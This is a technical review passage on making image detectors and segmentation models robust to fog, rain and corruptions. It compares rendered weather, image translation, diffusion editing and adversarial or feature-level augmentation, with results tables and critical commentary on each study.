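| 0.02 | 150 m | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.05 |

Sakaridis and colleagues define visibility as the distance at which $t$ falls to 5%, which is about $3.0/\beta$. Other researchers use $3.9/\beta$, which corresponds to 2%. A visibility of 150 metres means $\beta = 0.020$ under the first definition and 0.026 under the second, so comparing $\beta$ is safer than comparing visibility.

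The formula itself is easy to apply, but it needs the distance of every pixel. Cityscapes has depth estimates from pairs of cameras, and these contain errors and large holes. Sakaridis and colleagues repaired them in several steps:

1. They compared the left and right images and discarded depth values where the colours did not match.
2. They divided the image into about 2,000 small patches of similar colour and fitted a flat surface to the depth values in each reliable patch.
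3. They gave each unreliable patch the surface of a reliable one that was close to it in colour and position.
4. They calculated $t$ and smoothed it with a filter that keeps its edges aligned with the edges in the photograph.

Adding fog to simulated scenes doesn't require estimating depth, because the rendering software provides every distance exactly. *Semantic Understanding of Foggy Scenes with Purely Synthetic Data* (2019) adds fog to the computer-generated street scenes of Synscapes. This removes the errors that come from estimated depth, but the buildings and cars are artificial as well as the fog.

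### Results with rendered fog

Sakaridis and colleagues started from Dilation10, a convolutional segmentation model already trained on clear Cityscapes images. They fine-tuned it for about six passes over 498 Cityscapes images with rendered fog, using no clear images at this stage. They tested it on Foggy Driving, a set of 101 real photographs. The table gives mIoU over all classes and over the frequent classes.

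| Fine-tuning | All classes | Frequent classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.9 | 52.4 |
| Fog with $\beta = 0.005$ | 37.6 | 57.0 |
| Fog with $\beta = 0.01$ | 37.8 | 57.4 |
| Fog with $\beta = 0.02$ | 36.1 | 56.2 |

A gain of 2.9 points is good for only 498 images, although some of it may be due to chance because the test set has just 101 images. Thick training fog helped least, from which the researchers infer that Foggy Driving contains mostly light and medium fog. On rendered fog, each model kept its score when the fog was thinner than in its training images and lost accuracy when it was thicker. Training fog should therefore be about as thick as the thickest fog expected in use.

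The depth repair accounted for some of the gain. When the researchers instead filled each hole with the nearest known depth, mIoU was 36.2 rather than 37.8. The learning rate mattered more. Fine-tuning on the same foggy images with a constant rate, instead of one that shrank during training, gave 34.4, slightly less than no fine-tuning.

The study has no control run fine-tuned on clear images, so some of the gain in fog may have come from Dilation10 adjusting to the test crops, which were smaller than those it originally trained on. This probably explains little of the gain, since most of the fine-tuned models scored below the original on clear images. That loss was much smaller than the gain in fog.

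Removing fog from the test images worked less well than adding it to the training images. With three dehazing methods, the original model's mIoU was between 29.3 and 34.7, no higher than its score without dehazing. Sakaridis and colleagues point out that adding fog is a direct calculation, whereas removing it requires guessing what the fog hid.

Foggy training images can be added without hand-drawn labels. Sakaridis and colleagues rendered fog on another 20,000 Cityscapes images and labelled them with the clear-weather model's predictions on the clear versions, which raised the scores further. *Model Adaptation with Synthetic and Real Data* (2018) also adds unlabelled photographs of real fog and reports a large improvement in dense fog. Its test set has only 16 labelled dense-fog scenes, so the size of that improvement is uncertain.

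### Rendered rain

Rain is harder to render than fog because each streak has its own position, length and brightness. In *Physics-Based Rendering for Improving Robustness to Rain*, Halder, Lalonde and de Charette (2019) simulate the falling drops for a chosen rainfall rate, accounting for the car's speed and the camera's exposure time. They estimate the light each drop would pick up from its surroundings and draw its streak accordingly. They render drops too small to see individually as a thin fog.

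Training from scratch on these images failed to converge. Halder and colleagues instead fine-tuned models pretrained on clear images, in four stages with rain of 25, 50, 75 and 100 millimetres per hour. Each stage made ten passes over 1,000 rainy images. *Rain rendering for evaluating and improving robustness to bad weather* (Tremblay, Halder and colleagues, 2020) extended the work to YOLOv2, an older one-stage detector, with rain rendered on 1,000 clear images from nuScenes, a driving dataset recorded in Boston and Singapore. The table gives scores on real nuScenes images. Each pair of rows compares a model before and after fine-tuning.

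| Model | Fine-tuning | Clear | Real rain | Rainy test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN (boxes) | None | 19.5 | 10.1 | 1,000 |
| Faster R-CNN (boxes) | Rendered rain | 20.1 | 11.6 | 1,000 |
| YOLOv2 (boxes) | None | 32.5 | 16.3 | 609 |
| YOLOv2 (boxes) | Rendered rain | 33.5 | 19.7 | 609 |
| PSPNet (segmentation) | None | 40.8 | 18.7 | 25 |
| PSPNet (segmentation) | Rendered rain | 39.0 | 25.6 | 25 |

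Fine-tuning on rendered rain improves all three models in real rain, and the two detectors also gain slightly on clear images. The extra training alone probably did not cause the gains in rain, because it would have raised the clear-image scores by a similar amount. PSPNet's gain of 6.9 points looks the most impressive, but it is based on only 25 rainy images. In rendered rain at 100 millimetres per hour, fine-tuning raised PSPNet's score by only 2 points, from 52.0 to 54.0.

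Fine-tuning improved YOLOv2 much less in real rain than in rendered rain. Its AP rose by 10.6 points, from 20.4 to 31.0, in rendered rain of 200 millimetres per hour, but by only 3.4 points in real rain. Some difference is expected, since few real showers are that heavy. Tremblay and colleagues call the improvements in real rain "quite modest".

Another likely reason is that rain does more to an image than add streaks. Halder and colleagues' renderer leaves the road dry, while a wet road reflects headlights and buildings. *Towards Robust CNN-based Object Detection through Augmentation with Synthetic Rain Variations* (Volk, Müller and colleagues, 2019) darkens the image and adds drops on the windscreen as well as falling rain. Its method automatically searches for conditions in which a detector fails and adds them to the training data.

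Tijink, Tolstobrov and colleagues (2026), in *Rain Beyond Streaks*, take on the wet road. Their software, CascadeRS, uses one pretrained network to estimate depth and another to find the road and pavement. It then builds the weather in order:

1. It mirrors the scene onto the ground, blurs the reflection and blends it in.
2. It places puddles on the ground only, with irregular outlines that come from smooth random noise.
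3. It applies the fog formula and adds a thin mist near the road.
4. It draws ten layers of streaks at different distances, with long, bright streaks in front and short, faint ones behind.

CascadeRS needs no training. Tijink and colleagues cite earlier research in which cloud cover and puddles harmed segmentation more than rain streaks alone, so rendering wet ground may be more useful than rendering streaks.

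Detailed simulation is also slow. In tests by Tremblay and colleagues, adding rain of 100 millimetres per hour to a Cityscapes image took about 125 seconds on one processor core, so 1,000 images would take nearly 35 hours.

### Translating clear photographs into bad weather

A translation network learns to turn clear photographs into rainy or dark ones. CycleGAN, the usual choice, doesn't need photographs of the same street in both conditions. It trains one network to turn clear images into rainy ones, a second to turn them back, and two others to distinguish the results from real photographs. Training also penalises differences between the original image and the version converted to rain and back, which encourages the network to preserve the scene but doesn't guarantee it.

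Tremblay and colleagues trained CycleGAN on 19,685 clear and 5,419 rainy nuScenes images, then fine-tuned YOLOv2 on clear images it had translated into rainy ones. AP in real rain rose from 16.3 to 18.1, about half the gain from rendered rain, and clear AP was almost unchanged at 32.3. Rendering streaks on top of the translated images gave 19.7 in rain, the same as rendering alone, but lowered clear AP to 30.6. Translation had an advantage in this comparison because CycleGAN was trained on real rain from the same cameras as the test images. They also found that such networks perform poorly when adding rain to images from other datasets.

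*Vision in adverse weather* (2022) used CycleGAN to make night images and images with water droplets for training detectors in racing cars. Detectors trained only on generated droplets scored 1.2 points lower on images with real droplets than detectors trained on sunny images. Combining the different conditions in the training set gave an average gain of 4.4 points. The paper suggests that night images are easier to generate than images with droplets because they contain fewer colours and less detail.

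### Rendering, translation and style transfer compared

In *Robust Object Detection in Challenging Weather Conditions*, Gupta, Kotlyar and colleagues (2024) compared three sources of synthetic weather with real bad-weather images. They trained YOLOv5 on the clear and cloudy part of BDD100K and added about 1,000 synthetic images for each of fog, rain and snow. They rendered rain and snow more simply than the physical simulation does, by blurring random noise into streaks or flakes and blending it into a darkened, slightly foggy photograph. Their style transfer copies the look of bad-weather photographs instead of paintings.

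The tests used DAWN, a collection of images taken in severe real weather, and clear images from Udacity. The table gives AP for vehicles and people, all with ordinary colour and blending augmentations. The last column is calculated from the three before it.

| Images added | Clear | Fog | Rain | Snow | Average in bad weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2 | 51.9 | 50.6 | 48.7 | 50.4 |
| Real fog, rain and snow | 48.4 | 52.3 | 47.4 | 50.9 | 50.2 |
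| Rendered | 48.3 | 51.5 | 50.7 | 49.6 | 50.6 |
| CycleGAN | 48.1 | 50.8 | 49.5 | 48.8 | 49.7 |
| Style transfer | 48.0 | 52.1 | 51.2 | 49.8 | 51.0 |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that real bad-weather images work best overall. Their scores support this for fog and snow, but adding real images lowered AP in rain by 3.2 points and, on average, was no better than adding nothing. The mild rain in BDD100K could explain why the real images did not help in rain, but not why they lowered AP. Each score comes from one run, so chance probably accounts for a good deal of differences this size.

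Adding synthetic images never changed the average by more than 0.7 points. The colour and blending augmentations had a larger effect. With only geometric edits and mosaics (several images tiled into one), the detector trained without added weather averaged 48.5, almost two points lower. There may also have been too few synthetic images to matter. Going by the weather counts in *Time to Shine*, the training set probably contained well over 50,000 real images, so the roughly 3,000 synthetic ones made up about 5%.

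### Whole scenes from a text prompt

Rothmeier and colleagues generated entire driving scenes with Midjourney, a commercial text-to-image model. They used ChatGPT to write 300 descriptions for each of fog, rain and snow, then generated about 18,000 pictures from them in Midjourney. They selected 1,538 and drew boxes around the cars by hand, so the method avoids photographing bad weather but still requires labelling by hand.

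They fine-tuned four detectors, all pretrained on COCO. The standard training set had 1,024 clear images. For each synthetic version, they replaced half of these with 512 generated images of one kind of weather. For the "overlay" row, they kept all 1,024 clear photographs and applied the fog corruption of Michaelis and colleagues to half of them, each with a 25% chance. The table gives AP for cars with Faster R-CNN.

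| Training images | Clear | Fog | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO only, no fine-tuning | 39.6 | 50.0 | 40.4 | 51.9 |
| 1,024 clear | 43.0 | 49.2 | 43.0 | 53.7 |
| 1,024 clear, fog overlay | 43.0 | 51.3 | 43.7 | 54.1 |
| 512 clear, 512 generated fog | 42.3 | 53.2 | 43.6 | 55.5 |
| 512 clear, 512 generated rain | 41.9 | 49.7 | 43.4 | 55.6 |
| 512 clear, 512 generated snow | 42.2 | 50.3 | 43.2 | 56.1 |
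| 2,048 clear | 42.9 | 48.9 | 43.5 | 53.9 |
| 512 clear, 1,538 generated | 41.9 | 52.4 | 43.7 | 56.1 |

Each column averages scores from different test sets, including ACDC, BDD100K, nuScenes and Flickr photographs, so a higher score in fog than in clear weather doesn't mean fog is easier. The fog column probably also includes the rendered fog of Foggy Cityscapes.

Training with generated fog raises AP in fog by 4.0 points compared with training on clear images, but lowers it on clear images by 0.7 points. Compared with training on 2,048 clear images, using all the generated images raises AP by 3.5 points in fog and 2.2 in snow, and lowers it by 1.0 on clear images. On 200 real photographs of heavy fog, Faster R-CNN scored 13.9% higher (a relative gain) when trained with generated fog than with clear images.

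Training on generated rain images raises the score by only 0.4 points in rain but by 1.9 in snow, which suggests that part of the benefit comes from variety in the scenes rather than from the weather. Rothmeier and colleagues measured more variety among their generated images than in real driving datasets. Their control adds only more BDD100K photographs, so it can't separate the effect of variety from that of weather.

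Training with the simple fog overlay raises the score in fog by 2.1 points, half as much as training with the Midjourney images, without lowering the score on clear images. With SSD, another of the four detectors, the overlay adds 1.1 points and generated fog adds 1.3. Rothmeier and colleagues conclude that overlays bring no significant benefit, which is fair for streaks, snowflakes and raindrops but understates the benefit of the fog overlay.

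A more serious problem is that two of the detectors scored lower in fog after fine-tuning, even with the generated images, than they had with their COCO weights. RetinaNet scored 45.0 with its COCO weights, 38.3 after fine-tuning on 1,024 clear images, and 43.3 with all the generated ones. FCOS, a similar one-stage detector, went from 44.8 to 41.0 and then 44.5. For these two, the generated images mostly recovered accuracy lost by fine-tuning on a small clear dataset. The researchers set the COCO comparison aside because COCO is so much larger, but a developer who already has a COCO detector needs to know whether fine-tuning improves it.

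### Editing labelled photographs with diffusion models

Diffusion models create images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step, guided by a text description. They can also edit a labelled photograph, which would spare the hand labelling that *Time to Shine* needed. *Benchmarking Semantic Segmentation Models via Appearance and Geometry Attribute Editing* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) edits photographs with a pipeline called Gen4Seg. A language model changes the description of a photograph, for example by adding snow. The diffusion model then works backwards to find the noise that would reproduce the original, and generates a new image from that noise using the new description.

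To keep the layout, Gen4Seg copies some of the model's internal features from the reconstruction of the original into the edited version. It also uses ControlNet, an add-on that steers the image towards a given segmentation mask. Finally, it discards poor images automatically.

Yin and colleagues designed the pipeline mainly to test segmentation models, but they also report that training on its images improves accuracy on both ordinary and unfamiliar images. Because the pipeline changes colours, materials, styles and the size and position of objects as well as the weather, this result doesn't show how much the weather edits contribute or how well they prepare a model for real fog.

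Video world models, which generate whole driving sequences, make the labelling problem harder because a car's box has to follow it through every frame. The weather also has to stay consistent between frames. Rendered rain stays consistent because the simulator tracks each drop, but CycleGAN translates each frame separately, so its weather may not. A developer considering generated video should ask for the same evidence as for single images, namely scores on real bad weather and on clear images, compared with a baseline trained on equally many extra clear frames.

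### How added weather damages labels

An edited image can look realistic but still harm training if its labels no longer match. If the edit removes a pedestrian but leaves the box, the detector learns to report pedestrians on an empty road. If the edit adds a car without a box, the detector learns to ignore that car. In segmentation, even a slight change to an object's outline makes some pixel labels wrong.

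Yin and colleagues use the term "edits leakage" for changes that spread beyond the part of the image the edit should affect. They found that existing editing methods removed background objects, reshaped objects and left false detail along their borders. Gupta and colleagues saw something similar with CycleGAN, which altered the scenes substantially, and they blame this for its weak results in their comparison.

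For each method and type of weather, Gupta and colleagues started with 1,500 clear photographs and kept about 1,000 after rechecking the labels by hand. A strong model trained on clear images can reduce this manual work by processing each edited picture, so that a person can inspect the ones where its output disagrees with the labels. Automatically deleting every disagreement would remove the most valuable training examples, because many disagreements will be objects that are correctly labelled but hard to see.

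Fully generated scenes can't have outdated labels, but Midjourney often deformed small, distant cars. Rothmeier and colleagues labelled only those that a person could still recognise. Small cars make up 8% to 12% of the cars in their generated images, compared with 28% in the real test sets. A detector trained mostly on such images gets too few examples of distant cars, which fog hides first.

### Weather without depth

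Some synthetic weather looks plausible at a glance but ignores distance. For example, *Prior-based Domain Adaptive Object Detection for Hazy and Rainy Conditions* (2019) makes rainy Cityscapes images by blending a randomly chosen mask of streaks onto each photograph. Real rain looks like long streaks close to the camera but merges into a haze farther away. Even the physics-based renderer of Tremblay and colleagues can draw a streak in front of an object that should hide it.

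Leaving out depth matters most for fog. A uniform haze fades a pedestrian at 10 metres as much as one at 100, so the detector trains on near objects that are too faint and far ones that are too clear. Sakaridis and colleagues found that correctly rendered fog helped most on parts of the scene more than 50 metres away. The score of a model trained on haze without depth should therefore lag most on distant objects, which a developer can check by scoring small and large objects separately.

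The fog overlay in *Time to Shine* needs no depth map, yet it improved all four detectors in fog, so it is a sensible choice when a dataset has no depth information. When depth is available, the fog formula takes little more computation than the overlay.

### Gains in one condition only

A model's average score across weather conditions can improve because of a gain in just one of them. Training Faster R-CNN on generated fog raised its score by 4.0 points in fog but only 0.6 in rain. Developers should therefore test separately on real images of fog, rain, snow and night, and include a condition absent from the training images.

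Test sets that contain only mild weather can also hide a method's benefit. Rothmeier and colleagues attribute the flat rain scores partly to test images that resemble clear weather. But the improvement was still minor on their smaller set with stronger rain, so mild test images can't be the whole explanation. Rain scores may not rise much until the training images include droplets on the lens, reflections and low light.

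### Realism scores and training value

Researchers often judge synthetic weather by how real it looks. In a user study by Tijink and colleagues, 77 people rated rainy pictures from 1 to 5. Pictures from CascadeRS received a 4 or 5 in 61% of ratings, and those from TPSeNCE, a translation network, in 60%. These ratings leave out a difference that matters for training, because TPSeNCE sometimes puts puddles outside the road and the researchers discarded those images before the study.

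The usual automatic score is the Fréchet inception distance (FID). It passes real and synthetic images through a pretrained classifier and compares the means $\mu$ and covariances $C$ of the two sets of features:

$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert\mu - \mu'\rVert^2 + \mathrm{tr}\left(C + C' - 2(CC')^{1/2}\right)$$

A lower FID means that the synthetic images, as a group, are more like the real ones. In *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025) tested whether a lower FID also means better training images. They took small images that other researchers had generated with a diffusion model, restyled some of them with AdaIN, and trained classifiers on mixtures of synthetic images and real photographs.

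On CIFAR-100, repainting 40% and 50% of the synthetic images raised their FID from 3.3 to 9.6 and 13.1, yet accuracy and corruption robustness peaked at those two settings. On TinyImageNet, a small version of ImageNet, classifiers trained only on synthetic images were most robust when all of those images were repainted, although this raised FID from 17.7 to 39.1. Repainting raises FID because AdaIN replaces the statistics of an image's features, and FID measures similar statistics.

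These were classifiers, and neither FID nor AdaIN was designed for fog. Gupta and colleagues' detector results are consistent with the classifier results, though. Style transfer changed the photographs only slightly and gave the best average, while CycleGAN produced more complex weather patterns and gave the worst. FID can still help catch a broken generator, but it is a poor basis for choosing between working ones. A short training run on each generator's images, scored on real images, is a better test.

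### How many synthetic images to mix in

Rothmeier and colleagues varied the share of generated images in a training set of about 1,536 images from 0% to 100%, in steps of 20 percentage points. AP on clear images fell gradually as the share grew. AP in fog and snow rose until generated images made up 80% of the set. With generated images alone, AP dropped sharply in every condition, including those the generated images depicted.

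The 80% figure comes from one detector, one small training set and scenes generated by one model. With tens of thousands of clear photographs, reaching that share would take an enormous number of generated ones. Repeating a small generated set many times per pass would raise the share, but the detector might memorise it. For a small dataset, a half-and-half mixture is a reasonable start, since it gave Faster R-CNN most of its gain in fog and snow.

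Sakaridis and colleagues fine-tuned their model without any clear images, and it still improved on real fog with only a small loss on clear images. Their foggy images were real photographs with fog added, and the model had already learned from clear Cityscapes images, so leaving out clear images was less risky than training a detector to recognize cars from Midjourney pictures alone. Photographs with rendered weather can probably make up a larger share of training data than generated scenes can.

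Rendered fog is the easiest thing to try for a team with labelled clear images and either depth maps or a network that estimates them. It makes sense to fine-tune a trained model with a shrinking learning rate, mix several values of $\beta$ up to the thickest fog expected, and run the same schedule on clear images as a control. Rendered rain is a sensible next step, with wet ground if the software allows it. Generated scenes are worth the labelling effort mainly when the real dataset is small or shows few kinds of places.

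## Perturbing features and adding adversarial examples during training

Some methods add a faint perturbation or a tint that raises the model's loss, and others alter the network's internal features during training. Neither approach moves or removes objects, so the boxes and masks stay valid. By contrast, repainting, noise patches and rendered weather change the image visibly, and each can leave a box or mask that no longer fits.

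### Adversarial examples from the detector's own losses

In *Robust and Accurate Object Detection via Adversarial Learning*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2021) first tried two strong ImageNet training recipes as starting points for EfficientDet, Google's family of one-stage detectors. Fine-tuning on COCO removed most of the gains, so they moved the augmentation into fine-tuning. Their method, Det-AdvProp, trains the detector on images altered slightly to raise its loss.

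A detector minimises a classification loss $L_{cls}$ and a box loss $L_{loc}$ together. For each image $x$, Det-AdvProp makes one altered copy per loss by moving every pixel a small step $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises that loss:

$$\hat{x}_{cls} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L_{cls}), \qquad \hat{x}_{loc} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L_{loc})$$

One method makes two adversarial copies of each training image, one to raise the detector's classification loss and one to raise its localization loss. It keeps whichever copy gives the larger total loss and trains the detector on both that copy and the original. Raising the total loss directly would be simpler, but the two losses often call for opposite changes to a pixel, which partly cancel.

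Det-AdvProp also changes batch normalization, which rescales the features in each layer by their mean and variance. Altered images shift these statistics, and averaging them over clean and altered images gives values that suit neither. The method therefore keeps separate statistics for the altered images and discards them after training, so the finished detector is no slower.

Chen and colleagues trained six sizes of EfficientDet for 300 epochs. The table gives AP.

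| Detector | COCO, standard | COCO, Det-AdvProp | COCO-C, standard | COCO-C, Det-AdvProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D0 | 34.3 | 34.7 | 21.4 | 22.2 |
| D1 | 40.2 | 40.5 | 24.4 | 25.6 |
| D2 | 43.5 | 43.8 | 26.7 | 27.6 |
| D3 | 46.8 | 47.6 | 28.8 | 30.8 |
| D4 | 49.3 | 49.8 | 30.1 | 32.8 |
| D5 | 51.3 | 51.8 | 31.4 | 33.7 |

Every size improves on both test sets, with larger gains on corrupted images than on clean ones. The gains are largest under noise, at about 4 points for Gaussian and shot noise. This is surprising because the perturbation strength is $\varepsilon = 1$, presumably one of 255 brightness levels, while Gaussian noise at severity 3 shifts a typical pixel by about 40 levels. However, the adversarial step shifts every pixel in the most harmful direction rather than at random.

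The reported gains on clean images are slightly inflated, because the researchers chose the attack for each detector size by its clean AP on the test images. They chose between a weaker attack, which pushes the detector towards a random wrong label, and a stronger one, which only raises the loss on the true label. With the stronger attack, the three small detectors lost 0.1 to 0.3 points on clean images, though D1 and D2 gained more under corruption.

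The rule for choosing between the two copies matters less than the paper suggests. Attacking the classification loss alone gives D5 an AP of 51.7 on clean images and 33.6 on corrupted ones, each 0.1 points below the full method. The rule helps D3 more, raising AP by 0.4 points on clean images and 0.3 on corrupted ones. Keeping both copies, with a third set of statistics, gave a clean AP 0.5 to 0.9 points below the full method.

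Det-AdvProp raised the AP of a RetinaNet with a ResNet-50 by half a point on clean images, to 36.1, and by 1.9 points on corrupted ones, to 19.7. As a rough comparison, adding stylized copies to the training set raised Faster R-CNN's AP by 2.2 points on COCO-C but lowered it by 1.7 points on clean images. The RetinaNet baseline scores are identical to those Michaelis and colleagues published, so Chen and colleagues may have copied them, and part of Det-AdvProp's gain could come from other differences in training.

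### Training for worst-case attacks

Det-AdvProp uses adversarial examples to make a better detector for ordinary images. Adversarial training in the strict sense aims to withstand an attacker, and it lowers clean accuracy far more. Dong, Wei and Lin (2022) report in *Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector* that SSD scores 77.5 on clean Pascal VOC images and 1.8 under attack. After training with MTD, the method of *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection* (2019), it scores only 48.0 on clean images. Det-AdvProp takes its selection rule from MTD, so the rule can't explain MTD's large drop in clean accuracy.

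Dong and colleagues looked for the cause by training an MTD detector for a few more steps on either clean or attacked images and measuring the loss on the other kind. Steps on clean images raised the loss on most attacked images, and steps on attacked images raised the loss on clean images even more. The gradients from the two kinds of image also interfered strongly, and in the first few layers they sometimes pointed in opposite directions.

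Dong and colleagues' own detector, RobustDet, processes clean and attacked images with partly different weights. A small added network estimates the type of perturbation from the input and mixes several sets of convolution filters accordingly. During training, RobustDet must also reconstruct the clean image from its features. Unlike Det-AdvProp, it keeps its extra components at test time, because images may be attacked then. Dong and colleagues report clean accuracy on VOC close to that of standard SSD, but *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) notes that accuracy is still at least 20 points lower on attacked images than on clean ones.

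### Natural shifts on COCO-O

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *COCO-O*, tested whether either kind of adversarial training helps on images without added corruptions or attacks. They collected 6,782 internet images covering COCO's 80 classes, in six groups: bad weather, paintings, cartoons, sketches, tattoos and handmade objects such as toys. The table gives AP. The clean score for stylized training is calculated from the 0.7-point loss they report.

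| Detector | Training | COCO | COCO-O |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | Standard | 37.4 | 16.4 |
| Faster R-CNN | Stylized images | 36.7 | 20.4 |
| EfficientDet-D1 | Standard | 40.2 | 22.0 |
| EfficientDet-D1 | Det-AdvProp | 40.8 | 22.9 |
| SSD | Standard | 42.0 | 18.7 |
| SSD | RobustDet | 31.0 | 13.7 |

Det-AdvProp gains 0.6 points on clean images and 0.9 on COCO-O, so some of its COCO-O gain could come from a slightly better detector. Mao and colleagues correct for this with effective robustness, which subtracts 0.45 times the clean AP from the COCO-O AP. By that measure, Det-AdvProp gains 0.7 points and stylized training gains 4.5. But the score for stylized training implies a clean AP of about 36.2, so its clean loss may be nearer 1.2 points than 0.7.

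The comparison also favours stylization because more than half of COCO-O consists of paintings, cartoons and sketches, and a detector trained on photographs repainted as paintings has already seen similar images. The table averages results over all six groups, so it shows little about rain or fog.

RobustDet scores 11 points lower than standard SSD on clean images and 5 points lower on COCO-O. Both models retain 44% of their clean score on COCO-O, so RobustDet's defence against attacks does not protect it against natural changes. The SSD scores are probably AP at the 0.5 threshold, because SSD normally scores well below 42 on COCO's stricter average. If so, the two SSD rows can be compared with each other but not with the other rows.

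### Random statistics inside the network

Fan, Segu and colleagues (2022), in *Normalization Perturbation*, use the idea behind AdaIN but skip both the painting and the decoder. They alter the statistics of the detector's own early features at random and let training continue from there. For a channel with features $x$ and mean $\mu_c$, the new features are

$$y = \alpha x + (\beta - \alpha)\mu_c$$

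where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are random numbers centred on 1, drawn anew for each image and channel. The spread is multiplied by $\alpha$ and the mean by $\beta$. If a channel has the values 2, 4 and 6, then $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 1.5$ turn them into 5, 6 and 7. The contrast halves and the level rises, much as in fog, but the strongest response stays in the same place.

The method acts after the first two stages of a ResNet-50, half of the time, and adds no weights or loss terms. Fan and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN on clear Cityscapes images and measured AP at the 0.5 threshold. BDD100K differs from Cityscapes mainly in its cameras and cities.

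| Training | Cityscapes | Foggy Cityscapes | BDD100K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.0 | 22.0 | 21.8 |
| Random styles applied to the images | 51.9 | 30.4 | 26.0 |
| Random styles applied to the features | 58.2 | 42.0 | 29.0 |
| Colour and blur edits of the images | 57.2 | 35.5 | 30.5 |
| Normalization perturbation | 58.7 | 44.0 | 30.1 |
| Normalization perturbation with colour and blur edits | 57.6 | 45.2 | 32.6 |

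Normalization perturbation doubles AP in rendered fog and slightly raises clean AP. It also improved a detector trained on daytime images from 31.4 to 36.2 on BDD100K's real night scenes. But on BDD100K as a whole, ordinary colour and blur edits work as well as normalization perturbation, and combining the two works best.

These gains are for changes in tone, place and lighting. Sensor noise differs because it adds false detail at single positions rather than just shifting a whole channel. When Fan and colleagues applied random changes to each activation separately, AP in fog rose only to 25.3.

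In the same paper, the standard detector in the table keeps the first two stages of its ResNet frozen at their ImageNet weights. Training them too raised clean AP from 58.1 to 59.5 but lowered AP in fog from 22.0 to 16.3. A developer who fine-tunes a ResNet for bad weather should probably keep these stages frozen, at least when training without augmentation.

### Adversarial colour statistics

Random statistics are sometimes too easy, and a model can be made to train on harder ones. Zhong, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Style Augmentation for Domain Generalized Urban-Scene Segmentation*, do this with AdvStyle, which works on the image itself and not on features. It computes the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of each colour channel, only six numbers per image, and moves them one step in the direction that raises the segmentation loss. It then rebuilds the image from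 the new values:

$$x^+ = \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\,\sigma^+ + \mu^+$$

The rebuilt image has a different tint, brightness and contrast, but every edge stays where it was. The network trains on the original and the rebuilt image together.

Zhong and colleagues trained DeepLabV3+ with a ResNet-50 on video game scenes and tested it on real street scenes. Mean mIoU over Cityscapes, BDD100K and Mapillary rose from 27.4 to 37.4, averaged over three runs. Random changes to the same six numbers reached 33.1, so searching for the hardest values accounted for a bit less than half of the gain. An older method that adversarially perturbs every pixel reached 34.0, which suggests that changing a few well-chosen numbers can help more than making small changes to every pixel.

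Game images differ from real street images mostly in colour and texture, which are what AdvStyle varies. The results don't show whether it helps with noise or blur, or how much accuracy the model loses on the images it trained on.

### Shifting the features of SegFormer

Channel-wise feature augmentation (CWFA), from Rodriguez Salgado and colleagues, was designed for transformers and tested on the full set of corruptions. It averages each channel over the whole image to get a vector $\bar{x}$, then adds a scaled copy of that vector to the features at every position:

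$$\hat{X}_{c,j,m} = X_{c,j,m} + \varepsilon\,\frac{\bar{x}_c}{\lVert\bar{x}\rVert_2}$$

Here $c$ is the channel, and $j$ and $m$ give the position. This is a special case of the formula for normalization perturbation, with $\alpha = 1$ and the same $\beta$ for all channels. For positive $\varepsilon$, $\beta$ is always above 1. CWFA is applied with a probability of 0.3 after each of SegFormer's four stages, with $\varepsilon = 9$ for the three small models and $\varepsilon = 15$ for the large ones. Each cell in the table gives mIoU without and with CWFA.

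| Model | Cityscapes, clean | Cityscapes, corrupted | ADE20K, clean | ADE20K, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B0 | 76.3 / 76.4 | 49.2 / 57.4 | 37.1 / 36.7 | 22.7 / 25.3 |
| B1 | 78.5 / 78.2 | 52.8 / 61.7 | 41.9 / 40.3 | 26.9 / 29.4 |
| B2 | 81.0 / 81.2 | 58.3 / 66.7 | 46.0 / 45.5 | 33.8 / 36.0 |
| B3 | 80.9 / 81.5 | 60.7 / 68.2 | 48.1 / 47.3 | 37.4 / 38.2 |
| B4 | 82.6 / 82.1 | 65.4 / 69.0 | 50.1 / 48.8 | 38.3 / 39.8 |
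| B5 | 82.4 / 82.2 | 66.7 / 69.3 | 50.9 / 49.8 | 38.4 / 40.5 |

On Cityscapes, the four smaller models gain 7.5 to 8.9 points under corruption and lose almost no clean accuracy. The two largest gain about 3 points, since they were already robust. On ADE20K, every model size loses clean accuracy (0.4 to 1.6 points), and B3 gains exactly as much under corruption as it loses on clean images. The paper's claim that CWFA leaves clean performance unaffected holds only for Cityscapes.

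Most of the gain comes from noise and snow, about 70% of it in B1. B1's average score over the four kinds of noise rises from 36.5 to 56.2, and its score under snow rises from 28.3 to 49.3. It also gains about 8 to 10 points each under frosted-glass blur, spatter, frost and JPEG compression. Its score in fog falls from 70.8 to 70.0, and the two largest models each lose more than 4 points under JPEG compression.

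The gain carries over to corruptions that look unlike the usual ones. On the second, dissimilar set, B0 improves from 43.1 to 49.5 and B5 from 58.8 to 63.9. This is better evidence of general robustness than there is for most augmentations, because many of them gain much less on such a set.

It is less clear why CWFA works. Rodriguez Salgado and colleagues argue that a corruption such as noise affects a whole channel alike, regardless of position in the image. Their ablations show that the averaging matters, because without it B0 is no more robust than the baseline. Random noise that is constant across each channel helps only a little (51.8, against 56.2 for CWFA and 50.5 for the baseline). But these results don't show that real noise shifts the features in the direction CWFA uses.

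The gain from CWFA also depends on the backbone. It adds 5.9 points under corruption to Twins-PCPVT, a transformer with global attention, but only 1.2 to Swin-T, whose attention stays within windows.

### Replacing unstable filters

*Suppress and Diversify* changes the weights of the first layers directly. It treats each filter, together with everything that feeds into it, as a pathway from the image to one channel. For a pathway $P$, an image $x$ and its corrupted version $h(x)$, the instability is

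$$D = \frac{\lVert P(x) - P(h(x))\rVert}{\lVert x - h(x)\rVert}$$

so a stable filter gives nearly the same output when the pixels change. In a ResNet-18, the share of stable features falls from layer to layer. The researchers also switched off half of the first-stage filters and retrained only a final linear layer. The gap between clean and corrupted accuracy was smaller when they kept the stable half.

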